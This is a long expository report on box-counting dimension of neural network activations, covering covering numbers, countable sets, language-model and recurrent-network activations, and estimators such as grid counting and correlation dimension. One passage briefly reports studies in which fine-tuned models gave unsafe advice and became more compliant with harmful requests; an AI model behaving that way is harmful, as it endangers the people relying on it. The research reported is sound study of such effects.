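# Box-counting dimension of neural network activations as an indicator of generalisation

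## What is box-counting dimension, and what does it measure in a network?

Box-counting dimension, or Minkowski dimension, measures how fast the number of equal boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. Halving the side of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a line and quadruples the number needed to cover a filled square. These factors are 2^1 and 2^2, and the exponent is the dimension. It can be a fraction for ragged sets, which is why the quantity comes from fractal geometry. Machine-learning researchers apply it, or related measures, to the internal states of neural networks, hoping to learn how many independent directions of variation a network has extracted from its data. Many take a low value as a sign that the network will perform well on new inputs.

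### From inputs to a cloud of points

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph, in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number per input. The numbers from a layer's n units form a vector, called the layer's activation for that input. This vector is a point in a space with n axes, one for each unit, so N inputs give N points.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) used this same picture for image classifiers in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, and called n the layer's embedding dimension. In VGG-16, a standard classifier of the 2010s, n is 802,816 after the first pooling stage and 4,096 in the last hidden layer.

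The points need not spread through all of that space. Photographs of a single mug differ in camera angle, distance and lighting, and a small change in any of these moves the activation only a little, so the points trace out something like a curved sheet with only a few directions to move in. A manifold is a smooth shape that looks flat under enough magnification, as a circle looks like a line up close and a sphere looks like a plane. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the claim that many of the high-dimensional datasets used in deep learning lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) extends the hypothesis to a network's learned representations. The activation manifold is the low-dimensional surface that a layer's activations are hypothesised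 to lie on or near.

The evidence for the manifold hypothesis is uneven. For images, Schulte and Rügamer cite 2023 work by Brown and colleagues, who found that pictures of different classes more likely lie on separate manifolds, possibly of different dimensions, than on one. For language models, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports direct evidence against the hypothesis, with statistical rejections at many individual tokens (the words and word fragments that such models read) in Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

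The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it, which can be smaller than the number needed in the surrounding space. A circle in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it. Ansuini and colleagues adapted VGG-16 to 1,440 rendered views of 40 objects and estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 19 at the fourth pooling stage, a layer with roughly 100,000 units. They used TwoNN, an estimator that compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, rather than box counting.

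Defining dimension as the "number of coordinates needed" can mislead when applied to a finite dataset. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single curve can pass through any finite collection of points, which would make every dataset one-dimensional, while the points taken alone have dimension zero. The survey concludes that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension, but the support of the distribution behind it does. The support is the smallest closed set that carries all of the distribution's probability. For a network, the relevant set is therefore the activations that the layer would produce over the whole distribution of inputs, and the recorded activations are only a sample from it.

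### Counting boxes

For a bounded set and a small length ε, the covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of boxes of side ε needed to cover the set. Balls of radius ε work equally well, because in a space of fixed dimension a box fits inside a ball of comparable size, and a ball fits inside a box of comparable size.

The packing number M(ε) is the largest number of points one can choose from the set so that every two are more than ε apart. When no more points can be added, every point of the set lies within ε of a chosen one, so balls of radius ε around the chosen points cover the set. If N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set, then N(ε) ≤ M(ε). A ball of radius ε cannot contain two points more than 2ε apart, so M(2ε) ≤ N(ε). Covering and packing therefore give the same count up to a factor of two in scale.

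The box-counting dimension is the limit of

log N(ε) / log(1/ε)

as ε goes to zero. In other words, if N(ε) grows like ε to the power −d, the dimension is d. Replacing N by M changes nothing, because a factor of two in ε adds only a constant to log(1/ε), and that constant becomes negligible as ε shrinks. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, for example, define the dimension by packing disjoint balls.

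Covering a segment of length 1 takes k boxes of side 1/k, so the ratio is log k / log k = 1. A unit square takes k² boxes, so the ratio is 2. The Cantor set is what remains of the segment from 0 to 1 after deleting its open middle third, then the open middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces of length 3⁻ⁿ, which cover the set. Fewer intervals of that length cannot cover it, because the left ends of the pieces all belong to the set and lie at least 2 × 3⁻ⁿ apart, so no interval can contain two of them. The ratio is therefore n log 2 / (n log 3), or about 0.631.

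| Box side ε | Segment | Square | Cantor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 1/9 | 9 | 81 | 4 |
| 1/27 | 27 | 729 | 8 |
| 1/81 | 81 | 6,561 | 16 |
| log N(ε) / log(1/ε) | 1 | 2 | 0.631 |

These examples are unusually simple. A segment of length 5 also has dimension 1, but it needs 5/ε boxes, so at ε = 0.01 the ratio log N(ε)/log(1/ε) is still about 1.35. The ratio approaches 1 slowly as ε shrinks, so in practice people plot log N(ε) against log(1/ε) and fit the slope over a range of box sizes.

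The limit may also fail to exist. One example is the set of decimals between 0 and 1 whose first digit is zero, whose digits 2 and 3 are free, whose digits 4 to 7 are zero, whose digits 8 to 15 are free, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The number of boxes of side 10⁻ᵏ depends on how many of the first k digits are free. About two thirds of them are free at the end of a free block and about one third at the end of a block of zeros, so the ratio keeps swinging between 2/3 and 1/3. Mathematicians usually handle this by taking two limits, which *Exceptional Points for Density Modulo 1* (2024) defines formally. The upper box dimension is the limit superior, the largest value to which the ratio keeps returning (here 2/3). The lower box dimension is the limit inferior, the smallest such value (here 1/3). When the two agree, their common value is the box-counting dimension.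 Birdal and colleagues use the upper box dimension.

In a network, N(ε) is roughly the number of activations that an observer could tell apart at resolution ε. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify an activation to that accuracy, and the dimension is the number of extra bits needed each time ε is halved, in the limit as ε approaches zero. The dimension cannot exceed the number of units in the layer, but it does not otherwise depend on that number or on the size of the cloud of activations.

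Box-counting dimension also takes a lot of data to measure. If the VGG-16 layer above had box-counting dimension 19, then once the boxes were small enough, halving their side length would multiply the number of occupied boxes by about 2¹⁹, or 524,000. But the 1,440 images can occupy at most 1,440 boxes. This partly explains why few studies of activations count boxes and most infer a dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

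### Other dimensions, and when they agree

Those studies usually aim at a different mathematical quantity, so the relations between the definitions matter.

Hausdorff dimension is also defined by covering the set with small pieces, but the pieces can differ in size. The total for a cover is the sum of its pieces' diameters, each raised to a power α. As the maximum permitted piece size shrinks, the smallest possible total goes to zero if α is above a critical value and grows without limit if α is below it. That critical value is the Hausdorff dimension. It is zero for every countable set and never exceeds the lower box dimension.

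The pointwise dimension of a probability distribution at a point x is the rate at which the probability inside a ball around x falls as the ball shrinks. Formally, it is the limit of log μ(B(x, r)) / log r as r goes to 0, where μ(B(x, r)) is the probability inside the ball of radius r around x. *On the Estimation of Pointwise Dimension* (Hidaka and Kashyap, 2013) works through the same three cases. If probability is spread evenly over a segment, the ball holds an amount proportional to r, so the dimension is 1. Over a square, the amount is proportional to r², so the dimension is 2. On the Cantor set, with half the probability going to each side at every deletion, the dimension is again log 2 / log 3.

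Correlation dimension uses pairs of points instead of a single ball. It measures how quickly the share of pairs within ε of each other falls as ε shrinks.

On a smooth d-dimensional manifold, all of these dimensions equal d, provided the probability has a well-behaved density. Binnie and colleagues go through the Hausdorff, box-counting and correlation versions. If the density stays between two positive bounds, a small ball of radius r centred on the manifold holds probability proportional to r to the power d, up to a constant factor. The number of such balls needed to cover the manifold grows like r to the power −d. Taking logarithms and the limit as r goes to zero removes the constants.

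Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimators most common in activation studies, TwoNN and related methods, target the pointwise dimension. These estimators' results apply to box-counting dimension only where the two dimensions are equal, which the manifold hypothesis would guarantee but which would be in doubt if the hypothesis failed. The two may differ for language models. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its embedding layer produces finitely many points, and its deeper layers produce at most countably many over all finite token sequences. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the true Hausdorff and pointwise dimensions are zero. The box-counting dimension of an infinite countable set can still be positive, because adding countably many points to a set can raise its box-counting dimension.

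### Three objects with a "dimension"

Papers on neural networks use "intrinsic dimension" for properties of different things, so it is easy to quote a result about one as if it were about another.

*IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) describes a classifier as an encoder followed by a classification head. It studies the dimension of the set of activations that the encoder outputs when the weights are fixed and the inputs vary.

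Box-counting dimension can also be applied to the path a network's weights take during training. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they define one point in a space with one axis per parameter. Birdal and colleagues use the upper box dimension of the set of all positions this point passes through during training. A smooth path has dimension 1 however many parameters there are, but the randomness in training can make the path rougher. A path of Brownian motion, the standard model of random jitter, has dimension 2. Studying these paths requires access to the training process, and Mordacq and colleagues note that intermediate checkpoints of large pretrained models are rarely available.

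Another kind of dimension is the number of trainable parameters that a task needs, which Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) called the intrinsic dimension of the objective landscape in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They start from a network's random initial weights, choose d random directions in parameter space, and let training move the weights only along combinations of those directions. They then increase d until training succeeds. Their toy problem has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and the only requirement is that each group have a prescribed sum. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the parameters can move without spoiling a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. For a network with 199,210 parameters that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, about 750 directions were enough to reach 90% of the performance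 of ordinary training.

Each hidden layer in that MNIST network has 200 units, so its activations cannot have a dimension above 200, whatever the inputs. The 750 therefore measures something other than the dimension of those activations.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. It shows that this generalises codimension, the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of the set. Enlarging the set of solutions can therefore only lower its intrinsic dimension or leave it unchanged, whereas its box-counting dimension can only rise or stay the same. For any bounded set, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of parameters, so it is the same for a single point and a solid ball, even though their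 box-counting dimensions are the lowest and highest possible.

Researchers still use the term this way in work on language models. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the fewest trained dimensions that reach a target performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on 13 parameters to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76% to 91%. This does not imply that the model's activations on those problems have 13 dimensions, because more than seven billion frozen parameters still shape them.

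### Four meanings of generalisation

"Generalisation" is just as overloaded.

The usual target in learning theory is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data from the training distribution and its error on the training data. Birdal and colleagues use the absolute difference between the expected loss over the distribution and the average loss over the training sample.

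Experimenters more often report test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model gets right. Ansuini and colleagues count a test image as correct if the true label is among the network's top five predictions. Test accuracy and the gap can rank models differently. A model with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of ten points, and a model with 70% and 69% has a gap of one, but hardly anyone would prefer the second. The two measures rank models the same way when every model compared fits its training data perfectly, because the gap then equals the test error. Mordacq and colleagues assume this in their theoretical set-up.

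Both measures rely on the assumption that new data come from the same source as the training data. Performance under distribution shift is measured without this assumption, for example by testing a system trained on scans from one hospital on scans from another. Its accuracy may hold steady or fall sharply, and the ordinary test set alone is not enough to predict which.

Recent work on language models also uses "generalisation" to mean how widely a trained behaviour appears in new situations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe medical advice and then counted how often they gave unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs or cooking. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised one behavioural tendency at a time in a set of 24 and scored the model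 on all the others. Fine-tuning for cooperation, for instance, made models more compliant with harmful requests. More generalisation in this sense is often worse, so we would have to interpret even a perfect predictor of it differently from a predictor of test accuracy.

The question is whether the box-counting dimension of a network's activations carries information about the generalisation gap, test accuracy, performance under shift, or the spread of a trained behaviour. The best-known results do not answer it directly. Ansuini and colleagues found that networks with lower-dimensional activations in the last hidden layer had higher test accuracy, but they estimated dimension with TwoNN rather than box counting. Birdal and colleagues proved a theorem relating box-counting dimension to the generalisation gap, but it concerns the trajectory of the weights during training.

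## Why can adding countably many points change the dimension?

A set is countable if one can list its members in a sequence without missing any. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable because one can order them by denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. Every countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero, but its box-counting dimension can be larger.

### A set and its closure

The closure of a set is the set together with every point it comes arbitrarily close to. Every number between 0 and 1 has fractions arbitrarily close to it, so the closure of the fractions between 0 and 1 is the whole segment from 0 to 1.

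A set and its closure always have the same box-counting dimension. Suppose that finitely many boxes of side ε, edges included, cover a set F. Any point outside these boxes is a positive distance from the nearest one, so F cannot come arbitrarily close to it. The boxes therefore cover the closure of F too. Any boxes that cover the closure also cover F, because the closure contains F. So N(ε) is the same for both sets at every ε, and so are the upper and lower box dimensions. The closure of the set of fractions between 0 and 1 is the whole segment, so the fractions have box-counting dimension 1.

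This argument does not apply to Hausdorff dimension, because its covers may use infinitely many pieces of different sizes. For a small length δ, we can place an interval of length δ/2 around the first fraction in the list, δ/4 around the second, δ/8 around the third, and so on. The sum of these lengths, each raised to a power α, is δ^α times the sum of a geometric series. For every α above zero, this sum shrinks to zero as δ does, so the Hausdorff dimension is zero. With α = 1 the lengths add up to δ, so intervals with a total length of one millionth can cover every fraction and still miss almost all of the segment. Finitely many intervals could not do this, since they would have to cover the closure.

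*Ergodic Theory, Geometric Measure Theory, Conformal Measures* (2020) lists the closure property among the ways box-counting dimension behaves worse than Hausdorff dimension. The property is useful, though, when working from samples. An infinite random sample from a distribution is countable, so its Hausdorff dimension is zero whatever the distribution. But with probability one the sample comes arbitrarily close to every point of the support, so its box-counting dimension equals that of the support.

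### Points that pile up

Closure does not explain every case. The points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on come arbitrarily close to only one point outside the set, 0. Adding 0 leaves the set countable, yet its box-counting dimension is 1/2. *Exceptional Points for Density Modulo 1* notes that countable closed sets may have positive box-counting dimension.

To see where the 1/2 comes from, take ε = 0.0001. The gap between 1/n and 1/(n+1) is 1/(n(n+1)), which is larger than 0.0001 for n up to 99. No interval of length 0.0001 can contain two of the first 100 points, so these points need 100 intervals. The remaining points lie between 0 and 1/101, which 100 more intervals can cover. N(0.0001) is therefore between 100 and 200.

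The same reasoning works at any scale ε. The gaps exceed ε up to about n = 1/√ε, so these points need about 1/√ε intervals, one for each. The remaining points lie in a stretch of length about √ε, which needs roughly √ε/ε = 1/√ε more intervals. So N(ε) is between one and two times ε^(−1/2), up to a few intervals, and the dimension is 1/2.

The dimension depends on how quickly the points accumulate. The points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … also approach 0, but a single interval of length ε = 2⁻ᵏ covers the k-th point and all later ones. At most k intervals therefore cover the whole set, and since log k / (k log 2) goes to zero, its box-counting dimension is 0.

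### When an added set matters

Adding a countable set often leaves the dimension unchanged. If some boxes cover A and others cover B, together they cover the union, so the covering number of the union is at most the sum of the covering numbers of A and B. That sum is at most twice the larger one, and the factor of two disappears in the limit, as constant factors did in the definition. The upper box dimension of the union is therefore the larger of the two upper box dimensions. Mathematicians call this finite stability, because repeating the argument extends it to any finite number of sets.

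With infinitely many sets, the factor of two becomes infinite and the argument fails. The fractions are a countable union of single points, each of dimension zero, but together they have dimension 1. So box-counting dimension lacks countable stability, the property that the dimension of a countable union is the largest dimension among its parts (or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that none of them exceeds).

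Upper box dimension is finitely stable, so adding a countable set B to a set A raises the dimension exactly when B has a larger upper box dimension than A. Adding the points 1/n to the Cantor set leaves its dimension at 0.631, because those points have dimension only 1/2. Adding them to a finite set raises the dimension from 0 to 1/2. Adding every point with rational coordinates in a unit square to one side of the square raises the dimension from 1 to 2. In a layer with 4,096 units, adding every point with rational coordinates in a 4,096-dimensional cube could likewise raise the dimension of the activations to 4,096.

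The rule needs the upper dimension, because the lower one is not even finitely stable. The earlier example of decimals with alternating blocks of free digits and zeros had lower box dimension 1/3. A second set with the blocks swapped, so that its digits are free wherever the first set has zeros, also has lower box dimension 1/3. But at any scale at least one of the two sets has at least half of its digits free, so their union has lower box dimension 1/2. *Box-counting fractal strings, zeta functions, and equivalent forms of Minkowski dimension* (2012) cites a more extreme construction in m-dimensional space of two sets with lower box dimension zero whose union has dimension m.

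Packing dimension repairs the instability. Its definition allows one to split a set into countably many pieces, take the upper box dimension of each piece, and record the largest. The packing dimension is the lowest value that one can reach, or approach, by choosing the split well:

dim_P E = inf { sup_i dim_B E_i : E ⊆ E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … },

where dim_B stands for the upper box dimension. *On the packing dimension of distance sets* (2025) describes this as "forcing" upper box dimension to be countably stable. A countable set splits into single points, so its packing dimension is zero, and adding it to a segment leaves the segment at 1. Packing dimension always lies between the Hausdorff and upper box dimensions, so on a smooth manifold, where those two agree, it agrees with them. *Frostman and Fourier characterisations of fractal dimensions* (2025) shows that this definition is equivalent to an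 older one based on packing measures.

The repaired definition is of little use in experiments. It considers every possible way of splitting the set, so there is no single count N(ε) to plot against ε. Any finite collection of activations can also be split into single points, so its dimension under this definition is zero, whichever network produced it.

### The activations of a language model

Schulte and Rügamer's earlier conclusion that a language model's activations have Hausdorff and pointwise dimension zero depends on the set of activations being countable. The set is countable as long as the model always computes the same activation for the same sequence. The proof for Hausdorff dimension is the shrinking-interval argument above, with balls instead of intervals. For pointwise dimension, if an activation occurs with positive probability c, then a ball around it has probability at least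 c, however small its radius r. As r shrinks to zero, the logarithm of the ball's probability stays between log c and 0 while log r goes to negative infinity, so their ratio goes to zero.

The box-counting dimension depends on whether the input length is limited. With a limit, there are only finitely many sequences, say M, so N(ε) never exceeds M. Since log M / log(1/ε) goes to zero as ε does, the box-counting dimension is zero for every bounded context length.

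This zero appears only at extremely small scales. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, M is about 10^4,699, so the bound on N(ε) forces the ratio below 1 only when ε is smaller than 10^−4,699. There is also little reason to expect different inputs to share an activation, which would make M smaller. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, different tokens after the same prefix give different activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the conditions under which the last layer's activations for a whole sequence determine that sequence.

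Without a limit on sequence length, the dimension can be positive. A transformer's attention layer computes weighted averages over the positions in a sequence. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) uses equal weights to average a string of zeros and ones. If k of the n tokens are ones, the average is k/n, so over all lengths the averages are exactly the fractions from 0 to 1. If one coordinate of the activation stores this average, the activations have a box-counting dimension of at least 1, because dropping the other coordinates cannot increase the number of boxes needed. Their Hausdorff dimension is still zero.

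The same paper proves that one attention layer can compute any function f(n) of the input length. The proof attaches a number p(i) to each position i, chosen so that the average of the first n numbers is f(n). This requires p(1) = f(1) and p(i) = i f(i) − (i−1) f(i−1) for i > 1. For f(n) = 1/n, the first position gets 1 and every later position gets 0. The activations are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a set with box-counting dimension 1/2.

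These networks are hand-built, so they show what the architecture permits but provide little evidence about trained models. There is evidence that activations pile up in trained models too. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that the final activations of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided the effect of positional information fades with distance. In Google's language model Gemma 7B, the gap between these activations for strings of repeated ones was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. But piling up does not guarantee a positive dimension, as the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on show, and the theorem does not establish how fast the activations pile up.

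Recurrent networks allow a more exact answer. They update a vector of activations each time they read a symbol. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks with small random weights, in which every update brings any two activation vectors closer together. Suppose there are four symbols and each update shrinks distances by a factor of exactly ten. There are 4ⁿ possible sequences of the last n symbols, and each confines the activation vector to a region about 10⁻ⁿ across. If the regions do not overlap, the count works as it did for the Cantor set, and the dimension is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.60.

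Real updates shrink some distances more than others, so Tiňo and Hammer prove an upper bound on the dimension from the weakest shrinkage and a lower bound from the strongest. The lower bound requires that different symbols send the network to separate regions. Both bounds grow with the entropy of the source, which here measures how fast the number of possible sequences grows with their length. They also tested the bounds with box counting, in one of the few studies to apply it to activations. They fed 10,000 random symbols from a four-letter alphabet to networks of five units, and the estimated dimensions fell between the bounds.

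The bounds strictly apply to the fractal that the activations approach as the sequences grow longer. Activations after finite sequences form a countable set, but they come arbitrarily close to every point of that fractal, so by the closure argument their box-counting dimension is at least as high. Their Hausdorff dimension is zero, so it carries no information about the source. These networks were untrained, so a positive, fractional dimension can come entirely from the input source and the size of the initial weights, and does not by itself show that a network has learned anything.

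Trained transformers can produce similar shapes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained one on sequences from a source with three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal observer of these sequences would assign a probability to each hidden state and update it after every token, and the possible combinations of probabilities form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to find a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activations where the points closely resembled this fractal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports a second, differently shaped fractal at an intermediate stage of transformers trained on the same kind of source. With a bounded context, either set has a true dimension of zero, and the fractal structure exists only at scales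 coarse enough for the individual points to blur together.

### Images and finite precision

Schulte and Rügamer restrict their zero-dimension result to models that read tokens. There is no meaningful halfway point between two words, they argue, whereas one can imagine changing one image smoothly into another, because the light that a camera records varies continuously. Digital storage does turn an image into a finite list of numbers, but they regard this as a technical approximation to a continuous object. (Their separate objection to dimension estimates that rise from one layer to the next covers both kinds of model.)

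*On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (Fadera, 2025) studies the set of states that a recurrent network settles into under a given family of continuous inputs. If the inputs come from a smooth d-dimensional system, the box-counting dimension of this set is at most d, however many units the network has. If the inputs can instead be any sequence of values from a solid region, then under some further conditions the set has the full dimension of the network's state space. Neither result applies to token inputs, which take only finitely many distinct values.

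Strictly speaking, though, the contrast between images and text disappears on a computer. The 16-bit formats common in language models have at most 65,536 values for each number, so a layer with n units has at most 65,536ⁿ possible activations. This set is finite, so every dimension in this report is zero for it, whether the inputs are images or text. The list of weight vectors that a training run produces is also finite, so its dimensions are zero too.

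Whether an activation set has a positive dimension therefore depends on which kinds of discreteness one ignores. Schulte and Rügamer ignore the rounding of pixel values but keep the discreteness of tokens, which is reasonable for describing the objects that the data represent. Someone interested in the shape of a model's activations at ordinary scales might reasonably ignore the discreteness of tokens as well. In both cases the measurable quantity is the slope of log N(ε) over a range of box sizes well above the rounding error.

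### What a finite number of extra points does

Adding m points to a set raises N(ε) by at most m, because each new point needs at most one new box. This does not change the dimension of a segment, because N(ε) grows without bound as ε → 0 while m stays fixed. But the added points can greatly raise or lower a dimension estimated over a limited range of box sizes.

A segment of length 1 needs 10 boxes of side 0.1 and 100 boxes of side 0.01, so the slope between these scales is log(100/10) / log 10 = 1. Suppose we add 100 outliers, far enough from the segment and from each other that each needs its own box at both scales. The counts become 110 and 200, and the slope drops to log(200/110) / log 10, or about 0.26.

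Now suppose we remove the outliers, place the segment in a unit square, and scatter 1,000 points at random over the square. The segment alone occupies 5 boxes of side 1/5 and 20 boxes of side 1/20, which gives a slope of 1. With the scattered points added, almost certainly all 25 boxes of side 1/5 are occupied, and on average about 369 of the 400 boxes of side 1/20 are. The slope is now log(369/25) / log 4, or about 1.9, close to the square's dimension of 2.

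| Box side | Segment alone | With 100 isolated outliers | With 1,000 scattered points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | about 1,040 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,100 | about 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,100 | about 11,000 |

With the outliers, the slope recovers from 0.26 to 0.74 and then 0.96 as the boxes shrink. The slope for the scattered points changes less predictably, because they look like a filled square when the boxes are large and like isolated outliers when the boxes are small. Between box sizes of 0.1 and 0.01, these two errors happen to cancel and the slope is about 1.02, close to the correct value, but between 0.01 and 0.001 it is only about 0.28.

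The same count gives a general bound. If the original set needs N₁ boxes of size ε₁ and N₂ boxes of a smaller size ε₂, adding m points can lower the slope by at most log(1 + m/N₁) / log(ε₁/ε₂) and raise it by at most log(1 + m/N₂) / log(ε₁/ε₂). With 100 extra points, a tenfold range of scales and N₁ = 1,000, the slope can fall by no more than about 0.04. Extra points have little effect on the estimate when they are few compared with the boxes the original set occupies, but they can dominate it otherwise.

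Experiments record only finitely many activations, so a dense countable set can never corrupt a measurement. A finite number of extra points can, however, and unusual inputs or a mixture of several kinds of input can easily supply enough of them to change the slope over the scales that a researcher fits.

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found a related effect in language models, using a nearest-neighbour estimator called GRIDE rather than box counting. GRIDE compares the distances from each point to its k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours. The researchers collected 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun and recorded the activation at that noun, varying the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Activations for the same noun tend to form a cluster. When k is smaller than the number of passages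 per noun, both neighbours can come from the point's own cluster, and the estimate describes how one word's activations vary with context. When k is at least twice that number, both neighbours must come from other clusters, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to each other.

Using fewer different nouns raised the estimate at values of k below this transition and lowered it at values above. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions when the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions had the higher estimate when the sample contained 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word and matched word frequencies. By finite stability, the upper box dimension of a finite union of clusters is that of the highest-dimensional cluster, however the clusters are arranged. At the scales that Osman and colleagues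 could measure, though, the arrangement was enough to change which part of speech had the higher estimate.

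## How is the dimension estimated from a finite sample?

Any finite set of activations has box-counting dimension zero, so an estimator has to infer the dimension of the larger set they were sampled from. It measures a quantity on the sample that would depend on d in a known way if the points came from a d-dimensional set.

### Counting occupied boxes

The most direct method divides the space into a grid of boxes of side ε and counts the boxes that contain at least one point. Dividing each coordinate of a point by ε and rounding down gives a list of whole numbers that identifies the point's box, so the number of different lists is the number of occupied boxes. Empty boxes need no computation, which makes the method feasible even in a space with thousands of axes. Repeating the count for smaller and smaller ε gives the log-log plot described earlier, and the slope of the line fitted to it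 is the estimate.

Grid boxes are fixed in place, so the grid count can exceed the covering number. In a space with D axes, a freely placed box of side ε can overlap up to 2^D grid boxes. This factor doesn't affect the dimension in the limit as ε goes to 0, but in a layer with 4,096 units it matters at every measurable scale. For example, two activations that differ by a thousandth of a box side in every unit share a box on a randomly placed grid with probability 0.999^4,096, or about 1.7%.

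### The plateau

A sample of n points can occupy at most n boxes. Once each occupied box holds only one point, shrinking the boxes further leaves the count at n, so the slope is zero whatever the shape of the set. The table gives the average counts for 10,000 points scattered at random in a three-dimensional unit cube.

| Box side | Boxes in the cube | Occupied boxes | Slope since previous box side |
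|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 1/4 | 64 | 64 | 3.00 |
| 1/8 | 512 | 512 | 3.00 |
| 1/16 | 4,096 | 3,740 | 2.87 |
| 1/32 | 32,768 | 8,618 | 1.20 |
| 1/64 | 262,144 | 9,812 | 0.19 |
| 1/128 | 2,097,152 | 9,976 | 0.02 |

The slope is 3 between box sizes 1/2 and 1/8, about 2.0 between 1/8 and 1/32, and about 0.7 between 1/16 and 1/64. All three slopes come from the same points, so the estimated dimension depends on the scaling range, which is the interval of box sizes used to fit the line.

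There is no standard rule for choosing this range. Jaquette and Schweinhart (2019), in *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology*, tried several rules and chose one based on how the count changes as the sample grows. They find the smallest box width at which the latest points added to the sample occupy no new boxes, and fit between that width and half of it. Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating fractal dimensions*, compute the slope between each pair of neighbouring scales, join consecutive slopes that nearly agree, and use the longest run. They warn that this procedure always returns a number, and it returned one even for a stock-market index that probably has no low-dimensional structure.

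The plateau also limits how large an estimate can be. Between box sizes ε₁ and ε₂, with ε₂ the smaller, the slope is

log(N(ε₂)/N(ε₁)) / log(ε₁/ε₂).

The count at ε₂ is at most n and the count at ε₁ is at least 1, so the slope cannot exceed log n / log(ε₁/ε₂). With 10,000 points and a tenfold range of scales, the ceiling is 4. With a million points it is 6. (A regression line through many evenly spaced scales can exceed the ceiling, but by no more than half.)

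Real samples usually fall short of this ceiling, because they reach it only if all the points share one box at the coarse scale and each point has its own box at the fine scale. For example, 10,000 random points in a ten-dimensional unit cube almost always occupy all 1,024 boxes of side 1/2, so the first halving gives the correct slope of 10. At the next halving they occupy only about 9,950 of the 1,048,576 boxes, and the slope drops to 3.3.

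### Counting well-separated points

In 2002 Kégl proposed estimating the dimension from the packing number M(r), the size of the largest set of sample points that are all more than r apart, instead of from a grid. Computing M(r) exactly is NP-hard, so the method approximates it greedily. It goes through the sample one point at a time and keeps a point only if it lies more than r from every point kept so far.

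By the same argument that linked covering to packing earlier, the greedy count lies between N(r) and M(r), which grow at the same rate. If the greedy counts at radii r₁ and r₂ are G₁ and G₂, with r₂ the smaller radius, the estimate is

(log G₂ − log G₁) / (log r₁ − log r₂).

The method needs only the distances between points, so the position of a grid cannot affect it. Binnie and colleagues consider it particularly useful for unevenly distributed data. But it can never keep more than n points, so it has the same plateau and ceiling as box counting. It is also slow. If all 10,000 points of a sample are more than r apart, the program must compute about 50 million distances for that radius. Binnie and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because their implementation took too long.

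### Counting pairs

The correlation dimension method can estimate higher dimensions than box counting from the same sample because it counts pairs of points. It computes the distances between points, finds the share C(ε) of pairs closer than ε, and fits the slope of log C(ε) against log ε.

A sample of 10,000 points contains about 50 million pairs, so C(ε) can fall from 1 to about 1 in 50 million before no pairs are left. This limits the slope to just under 8 over a tenfold range of scales. Eckmann and Ruelle published a similar ceiling in 1992, 2 log n / log(1/ρ), where n is the number of points and ρ is the scale as a fraction of the set's diameter. With ρ = 0.1, Datseris and colleagues calculate ceilings of 5.4 for 500 points, 8 for 10,000 and 10 for 100,000. These ceilings are twice those for box counting because the number of pairs grows like n².

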